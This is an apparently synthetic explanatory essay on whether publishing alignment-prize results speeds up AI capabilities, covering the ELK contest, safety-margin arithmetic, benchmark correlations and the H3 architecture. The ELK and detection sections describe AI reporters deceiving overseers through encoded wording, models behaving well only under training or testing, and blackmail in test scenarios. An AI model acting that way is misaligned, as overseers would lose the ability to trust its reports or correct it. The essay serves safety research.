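# Capability spillover and hazard from publicly rewarding AI alignment breakthroughs

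## What would a large alignment prize reward, and what could go wrong when its results are public?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. The problem gets harder as systems improve. Most people can tell whether a summary of a letter is faithful to the letter, but few could say whether a long proof or a large body of computer code does what its author claims. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree, according to Singh, in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*

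Most of the results an alignment prize might reward belong to interpretability, robust training or oversight.

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network performs well. No programmer writes the rules it ends up following. The Future Fund, a grant-maker funded by the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, once suggested a prize for fully reverse engineering a network the size of GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier. The winner would have to explain what every part of the network does.

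Robust training aims to keep a model behaving well when it receives unusual inputs, is attacked or is trained further. Another idea from the Future Fund, which Rethink Priorities quotes alongside the GoogLeNet one, was near-perfect resistance to adversarial examples in vision, with no loss of average performance. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier mislabel it.

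Oversight covers the methods people use, often with help from AI, to judge and correct the work of AI systems, including work they could not judge unaided. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, illustrates the problem with a diamond in a room watched by a camera. A thief tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears on the screen after it is gone. An AI system that models the room may represent the theft correctly, and a good oversight method would extract that information. The categories overlap here, since ARC suspects that any solution requires looking inside the model as well as at its answers.

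### Grants, awards and inducement prizes

An inducement prize is a reward announced in advance for whoever meets a stated goal. *Pulling on AI safety with money*, an essay in favour of such prizes, warns that entrants will concentrate on whatever the sponsor specifies and may leave once they have the cash, so a badly chosen target wastes their talent. A grant, by contrast, pays chosen people before they have found anything. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced 60 grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and put the programme's total funding at £27 million.

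A retrospective award goes to work that already exists. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 for research on corrigibility, meaning that an AI system accepts correction from people. He had given out $27,000 in July and hoped to add more than $60,000 in December.

These arrangements differ in how much control the payer has over information. A grant-maker knows who is doing the work and can agree with them on what to publish. A retrospective award mostly draws attention to papers that anyone can already read. Harms hopes awards will become regular and large enough for researchers to aim at them, which would make them act much like inducement prizes. The sponsor of an inducement prize has to describe the goal to strangers and may not learn who is working on it until the entries arrive.

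### The billion-dollar question

The billion-dollar figure comes from Karnofsky (2022), *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, which listed problems whose answers might help philanthropists spend large sums well. One problem was to find an alignment result or product that would justify a $1 billion prize. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave three tests, and a result might pass any or all of them. It could reveal enough about how difficult alignment is to change many people's views. It could improve the odds that transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, turns out aligned. Or the pursuit of it could make many researchers' work more relevant and valuable. The sum was illustrative, and he thought the prize could be smaller or larger.

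All three tests concern benefits, but they have different implications for secrecy. A result can change many people's views only if many people can examine it, but a better training method could improve the odds even if only a handful of frontier developers (the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability) had it. If a sponsor wants the world to learn how hard alignment is, it more or less has to publish the results. A sponsor that mainly wants safer systems can still choose whether to publish them.

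Karnofsky expected the prize to be high-stakes even apart from its cost, because it would compete for attention and pull people away from their existing work, and it would be unfortunate if a better target turned up shortly after the launch. He also expected that defining the goal tightly enough to exclude spurious wins would take a lot of work. Four years later, in *AI safety prizes*, Delaney raised the idea of a grand prize of "perhaps billions" but doubted that anyone could specify a solution in enough detail.

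Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked into the idea in 2022 to decide whether to help set up a team to run such a contest. The investigator spent about 16 hours on it, had no other experience with prizes, and warned readers to expect mistakes. The numbers are best read as guesses, though the investigator showed the working behind them.

The investigator estimated, with 70% confidence, that an alignment prize would cost between $10 million and $2 billion. The low end assumes a $1 million pilot that fails, with running costs at ten times the prize money, and the high end allows for a full billion-dollar prize and a repeat. To estimate how much work the prize would attract, the investigator started from the Millennium Prizes, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000 for seven famous unsolved problems. An outside estimate put the work on one of these problems at one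 million hours, so the investigator assumed seven million hours for all seven over about twenty years. The investigator then guessed that an alignment prize might attract one fortieth of that effort in a middling case and a quarter in a very good one, and compared both with the roughly 3.1 million hours people had spent on AI safety research up to then.

| | Middling case (50th percentile) | Very good case (95th percentile) |
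|---|---|---|
| Research hours attracted | 175,000 | 1.75 million |
| Total AI safety hours to date, multiplied by | about 1.05 | about 1.5 |
| Cost per hour, $1 billion prize | about $5,700 | about $570 |
| Cost per hour, $100 million prize that attracts the same effort | about $570 | about $57 |

The investigator came to think that the comparison with mathematics was the weak point. Each Millennium Prize is worth $1 million, so seven million hours of work for $7 million comes to a dollar an hour, which suggests that mathematicians work on these problems for reasons other than money. Many would have done so without any prize. Alignment offers no equivalent of the standing gained by proving the Riemann hypothesis, and the investigator concluded that a prize of $10 million to $100 million would probably be better than one of $1 billion. Even the smaller prize would be worth running only if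 it offered a reasonable chance of solutions that nobody would otherwise find, or greatly raised the field's reach and prestige.

The investigator also listed several risks. A badly chosen question could lead many people to work on something unimportant or harmful. A contest that looked frivolous could damage the field's reputation, and entrants might stop trusting the judges if success depended on whether a few researchers liked a proposal. The money might do more good if spent on salaries. Publicity could popularise dangerous ideas, such as the belief that very powerful AI will arrive soon, and newcomers working on hard problems about advanced AI could discover ways to make it more capable. The investigator offered no remedy for this last risk but said that finding one seemed important.

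No sponsor is known to have announced an alignment prize on this scale by December 2026. Other fields did have million-dollar prizes. Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million* covers prizes for five problems in materials science, and Protos' *Winners of the Justin Sun Prize named… but still no prize* describes a mathematics award whose winners were named before it was clear what they would receive. A bill in the US Congress would have the National Science Foundation run AI competitions with prizes of at least $1 million, according to a summary from Senator Cory Booker's office, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026).

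### What the smaller contests produced

Alignment contests have so far been thousands of times smaller than Karnofsky's figure. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019. *From Announcement: AI alignment prize winners and next round* reports that the organisers, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, received over 40 entries in the first round and tripled the planned purse to $15,000. Interest then fell, and LessWrong, a discussion forum that hosted the contest, records 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds. Its page gives total winnings of $50,000, although the listed sums for each round add up to $60,000.

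ARC's contest of early 2022 was larger and more technical. It was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the general form of the diamond problem. Suppose one model, the predictor, has learnt to forecast what the camera will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about the room by reading the predictor's internal state. People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer, and two different kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A direct translator, as ARC calls it, converts what the predictor represents about the room into plain language. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as the answer. The two give the same answers unless someone fools the camera, in which case the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is still there.

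Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the direct translator, and ARC tried to describe a situation in which the method would fail. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample ARC had already published. Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter when its answers helped another AI system with some task, because they expected true answers to be more useful than false ones. ARC replied that a reporter could give false answers and encode the useful information in its choice of words. When some entrants restricted the wording, ARC described a subtler code, in which the reporter invents plausible details that people cannot check and encodes the information in those details. ARC awarded prizes to proposals that required this second counterexample.

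*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for $274,000 in all. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* had offered $50,000 for a promising idea that was new to ARC or took a new idea to defeat, but nobody won that sum. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, though several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. ARC admitted to making fuzzy judgment calls and applying slightly inconsistent standards.

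Other prizes went to work on questions about AI rather than to methods. The EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page lists $225,000 in prizes for six essays on AI timelines and risk in 2023. Judging by their published results, none of these contests produced a method that a developer could use directly. Although they help show how ideas spread through a contest, they are poor evidence of how much damage a very valuable result could do.

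### Three ways a true result can do harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition concerns true information, the hazard is greater when a prize succeeds, since a method that works may also work for people the sponsor never had in mind. Bostrom also described attention hazards, in which harm comes from drawing attention to something already known. A billion-dollar prize would draw a great deal of attention to the research it rewards.

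One possible harm is that a safety result also makes AI systems more capable, or brings more capable systems sooner. The extent of this effect is called capability spillover. For example, if people gain a reliable way to judge work that they could not judge unaided, developers can use those judgments to train systems to do more of that work. Some spillover may be acceptable, depending on how it affects the safety margin, which is the time by which adequate safety methods precede the systems that need them. If a result brings the methods forward by two years and the systems by one, the margin grows by a year. If those figures are reversed, the margin shrinks by a year, and it becomes negative if the methods end up arriving after the systems.

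A second harm is that published results can help attackers find a system's attack surface, the parts through which they can try to make it fail. An attacker could use a complete account of how a model recognises a dangerous request to work out which computations to disturb. Researchers working on robust training often have to demonstrate successful attacks to show that a defence improves on earlier ones. Attackers could use these results against systems already in use, whose owners may not have adopted the new defence.

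The third harm is that methods for detecting whether a model is deceptive, backdoored (trained to misbehave when it meets a hidden trigger) or otherwise unsafe stop working. Once a test is famous, developers may adjust their training until their models pass it, perhaps without fixing the fault it was meant to find. A capable model might also have read about the test during training and behave differently under it. If people keep relying on a test that has failed in this way, it is worse than no test. The ELK contest raised a theoretical version of this problem. Some entrants wanted to recognise a human simulator by its resemblance to a model that predicts what people believe, and ARC answered that a more complicated, disguised simulator would show no useful resemblance.

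Rethink Priorities' list includes the spur to capabilities. It does not mention attackers or the decay of detection methods.

### Where information escapes

A contest releases information from the day it opens, so a sponsor who thinks only about the winning paper will notice the risk late. ARC had good reasons to run its contest openly, since it wanted to help newcomers understand the problem. Its rules show what information an open contest releases.

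The sponsor publishes the problem statement first. ARC published a technical report and a list of nine features of hard cases, which entrants needed. One feature was tampering that leaves nothing suspicious for a person to see. In a contest with higher stakes, attackers would learn from the same kind of document which weaknesses the sponsor could not yet fix, and developers could train against a precise standard for winning.

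Losing entries are harder to control. Of ARC's 197 proposals, 141 earned neither a prize nor an honourable mention. ARC did not post every submission, but it encouraged entrants to post their own. It also cautioned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value. A team that had spent years on a billion-dollar problem and lost would want something in return, and might publish the work or sell it. Prizes often carry a disclosure requirement, under which the winner must publish the method or hand it over before being paid. If the requirement covers only the winner, the losers can do as they like with their work.

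Judging entries can also make information public. The Alignment Research Center offered feedback on rough outlines and answered questions in public comments. When several people sent similar ideas, it reserved the right to describe the idea publicly before the contest ended, with credit and a counterexample. This was a sensible way to keep people from repeating each other's mistakes. The alternative is confidential adjudication, in which the judges don't make an entry's content public. They would still know the content themselves, and to judge a practical method, somebody would probably have to run it on a real model.

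The last step is publishing the winner. ARC's results post described the main families of proposals, covering about 90% of submissions, and explained how each could fail. A more cautious sponsor could impose an embargo, which lets only named recipients hold the result for a fixed period, or a staged release, which shares it with successively wider groups as conditions are met. Either would restrain the winner, but not a runner-up who had already posted much the same method. This may happen often, as ARC wrote that it had underestimated how much its entrants' proposals would converge.

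## How can a safety result speed up AI capabilities, and can the effect be measured?

If a team wins an alignment prize with a method that works and the sponsor publishes it, more capable AI systems might arrive sooner for any of four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. For example, keeping the method secret does little good if the harm comes from the announcement of a winner.

### Four routes to faster capabilities

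A safety method can speed up capabilities most directly by improving performance itself. For example, a developer that trains its next model with better judgments may get one that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary tasks as well as on dangerous ones. The developer then has a better product, and perhaps a better assistant for its own research. Oversight methods are especially likely to have this effect, because they are meant to get good work out of a system on tasks where people cannot easily check the answer. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, an essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, made this point about several of these methods, including learning from human feedback and debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge.

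A result can also help researchers design better models. If one team explains why part of a neural network works as it does, another can use the explanation to change how it builds or trains the next network. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes small improvements within the current approach, such as better training settings, from discoveries that change the approach, such as a new architecture. Its author, who claimed no expertise, guessed that most interpretability research would do little for the small improvements, because engineers can try out changes faster than they can study a model's insides. The author was less sure about the large discoveries, since one striking result might draw in a whole field that had treated interpretability as an academic curiosity. Researchers still disagree about whether publishing interpretability work has sped up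 capabilities.

A safety result can speed up AI capabilities by removing an obstacle to selling or deploying a system, even if it doesn't make that system more capable. For example, a model might be good enough to handle insurance claims but occasionally follow instructions hidden in a customer's letter, so insurers won't buy it. If a robust-training method fixes the fault, sales could rise and attract investment, and the developer could spend the money on a larger model.

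The evidence for this commercial route is thin. In the discussion under *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, one participant noted that a technique can unblock commercial use of existing architectures. Another thought promising results speed up AI mainly by attracting investment and start-ups, whose competition pushes everyone to look for further capabilities. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) is indirectly relevant. In its economic model of competing developers, cheaper inputs can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with extra computing power. A result that makes safe products cheaper to build might work similarly, since the developer could spend the savings on safety or performance.

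The remaining possibility is that the award, more than the method, speeds up development. If newspapers report that the winner has solved alignment, developers that had been holding back may go ahead. The winning method might produce a training signal that captures exactly what people want, yet do nothing about a model that behaves well in training only so that its developers won't change it, and then misbehaves in use. Developers that took the method for a complete solution could build a dangerous system they would otherwise have delayed. A reviewer who checked only for technical spillover would still approve the method, because it adds nothing to the system's capabilities.

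Researchers could publish such a method together with its flaws. This would help with readers who accept that the flaws matter, but would do little to persuade an executive who doubts that models can be deceptive at all. Keeping the method secret would prevent other researchers from criticising or completing it. Some developers may build advanced systems whether or not anyone has a solution. A partial solution would not hurry them and would probably make their systems somewhat safer, so the danger depends on how many developers are waiting for a solution, which nobody knows. A billion-dollar award would make the misunderstanding more likely than an ordinary paper would, because a panel of experts would be endorsing the result and awarding a great deal of money for it. A sponsor can easily reduce this risk by naming the award after the narrow problem it covers and having the judges list what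 remains unsolved.

### The arithmetic of the safety margin

If dangerous systems arrive at date T and adequate safety methods are ready at date S, the safety margin is T − S. A result that saves *a* months of safety work moves S earlier by *a*. If it also speeds up capabilities by *c* months, T moves earlier by *c*. The margin becomes (T − *c*) − (S − *a*), a change of *a* − *c* months.

The following figures are invented. They compare two ways of handling the same result.

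| Decision | Safety work saved (*a*) | Capabilities brought forward (*c*) | Change in margin (*a* − *c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish to everyone | 6 months | 2 months | +4 months |
| Release to a few developers | 4 months | 0.5 months | +3.5 months |

Publication is better by half a month because the work of the additional researchers who can build on the result outweighs the extra spillover. Restricting the result becomes better once publication's *c* exceeds 2.5, since 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. Publication still beats suppressing the result altogether until *c* reaches 6, so a spillover of three or four months is a reason to restrict the result rather than suppress it. An error of little more than half a month in *c* would reverse the choice between publishing and restricting, and nobody can currently estimate *c* that closely.

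Judging a result by its relative effect applies differential technological development, the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up those that enhance safety (Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues name AI and biotechnology among the idea's usual applications. It is easiest to use when the safe and the dangerous technology are separate things, such as a vaccine and a pathogen. An alignment result with a large spillover is both at once, so the sponsor cannot speed up one and slow down the other, and can only choose who gets the result and when.

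A four-month change matters more if it moves the margin from −2 to +2, so that the methods arrive in time, than if it moves the margin from −20 to −16, when they would still be late. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, a post on the EA Forum, distinguishes the order in which technologies arrive from their distance in time. A later arrival may help even if the order stays the same, because other work to reduce risk continues in the meantime.

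Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how a month of delay changes the risk of catastrophe. (The "prizes" are commercial leadership, not awards.) The paper models the period in which AI takes over AI research, and adds up the monthly risk into a cumulative hazard. An extra month gives safety knowledge time to grow, but also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. If safety research is slow enough, delay increases the cumulative hazard. In the paper's main scenario, a month of delay lowers it by 0.083. At that rate, a spillover that sped up development by two months would raise the scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe to about 79%. The model's inputs are illustrative, however, and Gan acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much hazard safety research removes.

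Gan's racing model also gives a reason to be careful with restricted release. In the model, three competing companies get through the period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common limit on research. If every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the 69-month pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. Giving a result with a large spillover to only two or three developers could instead speed up research by creating a lead worth racing for. Publishing one result is far from the complete openness in the model, and Gan points out that real releases come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. Still, a sponsor should not assume that *c* is small because few developers have the result, since they may be the ones best able to use it.

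### What would have happened anyway

Both *a* and *c* compare what happens if the result is published with what happens if it is not, so they depend on who else would have found it, and when. If another team would have published the same method three months later, publishing now can bring the safety work or the capabilities forward by about three months at most. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* makes the related point that researchers who rush into a newly fashionable area would otherwise have made progress somewhere else, so the rush may look like a bigger gain than it is.

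Frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to look for better training methods, so they may be weeks away from finding one that nobody would have adapted for safety. In that case, *c* is small but *a* can still be large. An unusual theoretical idea is less likely to help capabilities at all, but if it does, *c* could be large because nobody else was about to find it.

The sponsor of a very large prize hopes to pay for solutions that nobody would otherwise find. The more the prize succeeds at this, the harder it is to argue that the spillover from those solutions would have happened anyway.

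### Does alignment need more time in sequence?

People who publish work with some spillover often defend it by saying it helps alignment more than capabilities. Soares rejects this defence in *A note about differential technological development* because researchers' time is different from calendar time. Some work finishes sooner when more people join, but other work has to be done in order because each step depends on the one before.

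In his example, aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that many people can work on in parallel. The other 100 form four 25-year chains, which extra staff cannot shorten. If AGI is 26 years away, the chains finish with a year to spare. Suppose some research completes all 900 years of parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. The chains then finish a year late, despite the labour saved. Here *a* is zero and *c* is two years, so the margin falls from +1 year to −1.

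Soares thought that the work of observing how AI systems behave could mostly be divided among many people, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds mostly had to be done one step after another. If he is right, prize money would speed up the observational work more than the conceptual work, because it attracts more people.

Several commenters on the essay questioned how far its example applies to real research. One asked for quantities and suspected that effects on timing often matter less than other effects, such as changes in the attitudes of the people who will build advanced AI. Another asked whether capabilities research also has sequential parts. If it does, and a safety result speeds up only the shareable part, AGI does not arrive any sooner. That commenter guessed that Soares would expect little sequential capabilities work to remain. Epoch AI's *Parallelization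 constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers the same limit for AI systems that do research, and describes scenarios in which it slows or prevents an explosion of technological growth.

A critic objected that Soares had drawn his examples from mathematics and theory, and that engineering work is far easier to divide, citing the rapid progress of technology in wartime. A defender replied that engineers can divide up a problem only after someone has worked out what solving it would involve, and that alignment had not reached that stage.

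One commenter replied more hopefully that researchers may not need a complete theory. Methods good enough for today's systems could let those systems help align the next ones, and so on, as long as the methods stay ahead. The commenter called this alignment escape velocity. If it works, practical research on current models becomes part of the main sequence. Spillover could still do damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if developers replace each generation of systems twice as quickly, they have half as long to use it for safety research. A large *c* would then weaken later safety work as well as bring the deadline closer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) adds that automated research may speed up capabilities more than safety, because safety is harder to measure.

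The 25-year chains are an assumption, and the example uses dates at which two years change whether AGI or the safety work comes first. If AGI were five years away and the chains still took 25, a spillover of a few months would not change the order. The example's units still apply to a prize. A sponsor should count *a* as the number of months by which a result brings forward the completion of all the necessary safety methods, which can be very different from the amount of labour it saves.

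### What the Safetywashing study measured

This arithmetic is not much use without estimates of *c*. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured something related: whether models with more general ability also do better on tests labelled as safety tests. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then they found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, called the first principal component, or PC₁. The capability score of model *i* is its value on that combination, (B · PC₁)ᵢ. The combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation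 among chat models, so one number captured most of the difference between strong and weak models.

For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores. This measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree, from 1 if they agree completely to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability had a high correlation with one another, averaging 0.68. The researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

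| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|
| Hard questions and long texts, common in oversight research (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Moral knowledge (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Answers that people or AI judges prefer (Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench) | 0.62, 0.79 |
| Resistance to older text-based attacks (three benchmarks) | 0.46 to 0.82 |
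| Bias (three benchmarks) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Calibration error (correlation with accuracy) | 0.20 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Ethical behaviour in text-based games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lack of hazardous knowledge (three subjects) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the benchmarks closely tracked general capability. The overlap was smallest for bias, calibration and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, the habit of repeating the user's opinion. They also did worse on hazardous knowledge, but that is almost true by definition, because the test counts knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking as unsafe.

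The choice of metric could matter more than the choice of topic. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are right. One measure of calibration, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy among chat models. The Brier score, also used to measure calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Training the largest model could therefore be enough to win a prize for the best Brier score, but it would be less help in winning one for the lowest calibration error.

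Ren and colleagues left out interpretability, anomaly detection and trojans (hidden backdoors) because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Their results therefore don't cover some of the work that an alignment prize is most likely to reward.

### What later studies found

Later studies support the finding that overlap depends on the test, but they cast doubt on how much any single correlation means. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. This fits the Safetywashing study's distinction between what a model knows and how it tends to behave, although the two studies share several authors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), found that capability and safety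 were only partly correlated. Training aimed specifically at safety reduced vulnerability by more than general improvement would predict.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Ability, measured by two knowledge tests, correlated at 0.60 with success on ordinary tasks, but at only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer groups of models, the two safety correlations moved to 0.34 and −0.16, but the estimates were too uncertain to show a real change.

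Two of the safety benchmarks seemed to trade off against each other in a sample of seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. The Safetywashing study used 26 chat models, so some of its weaker correlations might not hold for a different selection of models. The strongest ones are probably more reliable.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) raises a problem that a larger sample does not solve. Across 421 models, a single component again explained most of the variation (79.4%). We would expect this if the models differed in one underlying ability, but also if developers had improved several separate abilities over the same years. A safety score could therefore rise with the capability score simply because both rise with time.

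The meaning of the benchmarks is also in doubt. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that they should measure a system's potential to cause harm, in which case GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons. Developers of safety benchmarks interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) often did not know whether anyone used their work. A sponsor that pays for a better score may therefore not change what AI companies do.

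### From correlations to the effect of one result

A sponsor cannot decide whether to publish a particular result from a correlation between benchmarks, even an accurate one, because the correlation only compares finished models. A high correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores means that more capable models tend to repeat fewer misconceptions. Spillover is the reverse effect, in which a method for reducing misconceptions makes a model more capable. Such a method might do that, or it might correct the misconceptions and change nothing else.

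A low correlation does not guarantee safety either. Resistance to jailbreaks had little positive correlation with capability in either study, but a good defence could let a developer sell a model it had been holding back. Journalists might also report the defence as a solution to alignment. Correlations do not give *c* in months or show whether a developer would have found the method by itself.

A sponsor could get a closer estimate by training two copies of the same model with the same computing power, using the winning method on only one of them, and comparing both on tests of general ability. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to stop holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular, but a prize's rules could require it. Suppose, as another invented example, that the method produced a gain equal to two months of the field's usual progress. Two months would then be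 a first estimate of *c* for the method's direct effect on performance. This estimate would be too high if developers adopted the method slowly or were about to find it themselves, and too low if the gain grew with the size of the model.

The experiment would not detect later designs based on the result, the sales and investment that followed from it, or developers' mistaken belief that they could now go faster. To estimate those effects, researchers have to look at what people did with earlier safety results.

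## Has interpretability research made AI systems more capable?

Interpretability research seems to have made AI systems a little more capable so far, mainly by giving designers of new architectures tests that take little compute. The best-documented case began in 2022, when researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, the circuits that let a language model continue a repeated pattern. Other teams turned the idea into test tasks and used them to design alternatives to the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. One of the first alternatives, H3, alarmed some alignment researchers, who argued for part of 2023 about whether to keep publishing interpretability work.

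### The dispute of 2023

Soares supported interpretability research but thought that researchers would eventually have to stop publishing some of it, because understanding AI models better could also help people improve them. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would improve capabilities, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But if researchers ever got far enough to make a real difference to alignment, he expected them to come across serious capability improvements before they had made anyone safe, so they would need to stop publishing before they succeeded. He hoped for a network of people at different organisations who would share results with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it more urgent to stop the open publication of research aimed directly at capabilities.

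A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, recalls that worry about the design helped prompt him and a colleague to write out the arguments for and against open publication. Publishing lets more people build on a result, including newcomers who don't know anyone in the field. It also exposes mistakes and helps persuade academics that the subject is serious. But an interpretability result might itself improve capabilities, or give somebody else an idea for doing so. Good tools might also shorten development, because engineers who can check directly whether a model has learnt a concept need fewer attempts to teach it. Publication can't be undone, and most machine-learning researchers who read a widely publicised paper will care more about capabilities than alignment.

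The two researchers suggested sharing riskier findings with fewer people. A basic insight into how networks work might go first to a few trusted people. A new probe (a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's internal state) or another example of a familiar kind of circuit could usually go to everyone. They also warned that a run of harmless papers proves little, because a few findings probably account for most of the effect.

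One sceptic challenged those worried about capability gains to name a substantial advance in the state of the art that interpretability had decisively influenced, and said the field had improved safety with almost no gain in capabilities. Another argued that publication ought to help interpretability more than capabilities, because far fewer people worked on it. Improving AI systems is usually hard even for people who are trying to, so interpretability researchers seemed unlikely to do it by accident.

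People worried about spillover replied that interpretability research had not made AI systems more capable only because its tools were poor. One asked readers to imagine understanding AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, so well that they could write out its methods by hand and throw away the network. He thought that level of understanding would improve capabilities a great deal, and that alignment needed about the same level. In his view, tools that fell far short of it were safe to publish but would not help much with alignment.

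Others doubted that interpretability would arrive as a single insight. They compared it to a software library that improves because thousands of people use it, report problems and fix them, which secrecy would prevent. One of them would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models. That trade would widen the safety margin if the tools brought adequate safety methods forward by more than six months.

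People who think interpretability research rarely improves capabilities would expect to find few examples of it doing so, but so would people who think it will help a great deal once it works. Finding few examples therefore doesn't settle which view is right. We can learn more from the cases where interpretability did influence capabilities, because the papers describe how.

### From induction heads to H3

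A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a document mentions Ada Kowalska and the name Ada comes up again later, an induction head finds the earlier Ada and raises the probability of the token that followed it, Kowalska. The Anthropic researchers argued that circuits like this account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from the text it is given. Few papers had connected a circuit with a model's overall performance. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), which made a similar connection, cited only the induction-heads work as another example.

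Transformers find earlier tokens with attention, which compares every token with all those before it. Doubling the length of the text therefore roughly quadruples the computation. A state space model instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it after each token, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. State space models did well on audio but badly on language.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tested small models on two tasks from the induction-heads research. In the first, a special marker appears in the middle of a random sequence and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed the marker the first time. In the second, called associative recall, the model sees pairs such as *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1*, then the letter *a*, and must answer *2*. Existing state space models did poorly, and Fu and colleagues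 concluded that the models lacked attention's ability to remember what came after a particular event and to compare tokens in different places.

They built H3 to supply both. Suppose the model has to remember that *a* goes with *3*. One component briefly stores recent tokens, so when *3* arrives the layer can detect that *a* came just before it. A multiplication then acts as a gate that passes *3* to a second component, which can store it for the rest of the sequence. When *a* appears again, another gate releases the *3*.

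The table compares the designs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Fu and colleagues tested two-layer models on the two small tasks. They measured perplexity on web text using 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
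| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap between state space models and transformers, which is good evidence that knowledge of a circuit helped people design a better model. The last two rows make the achievement look smaller. Fu and colleagues emphasised that H3 with two attention layers beat the transformer by a full point, but Gated State Spaces, which had failed the induction task, did almost as well once it also had two attention layers. Most of the hybrid's advantage therefore came from mixing the two kinds of layer, and only about 0.2 points depended on the H3 design.

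### Hyena and Mamba

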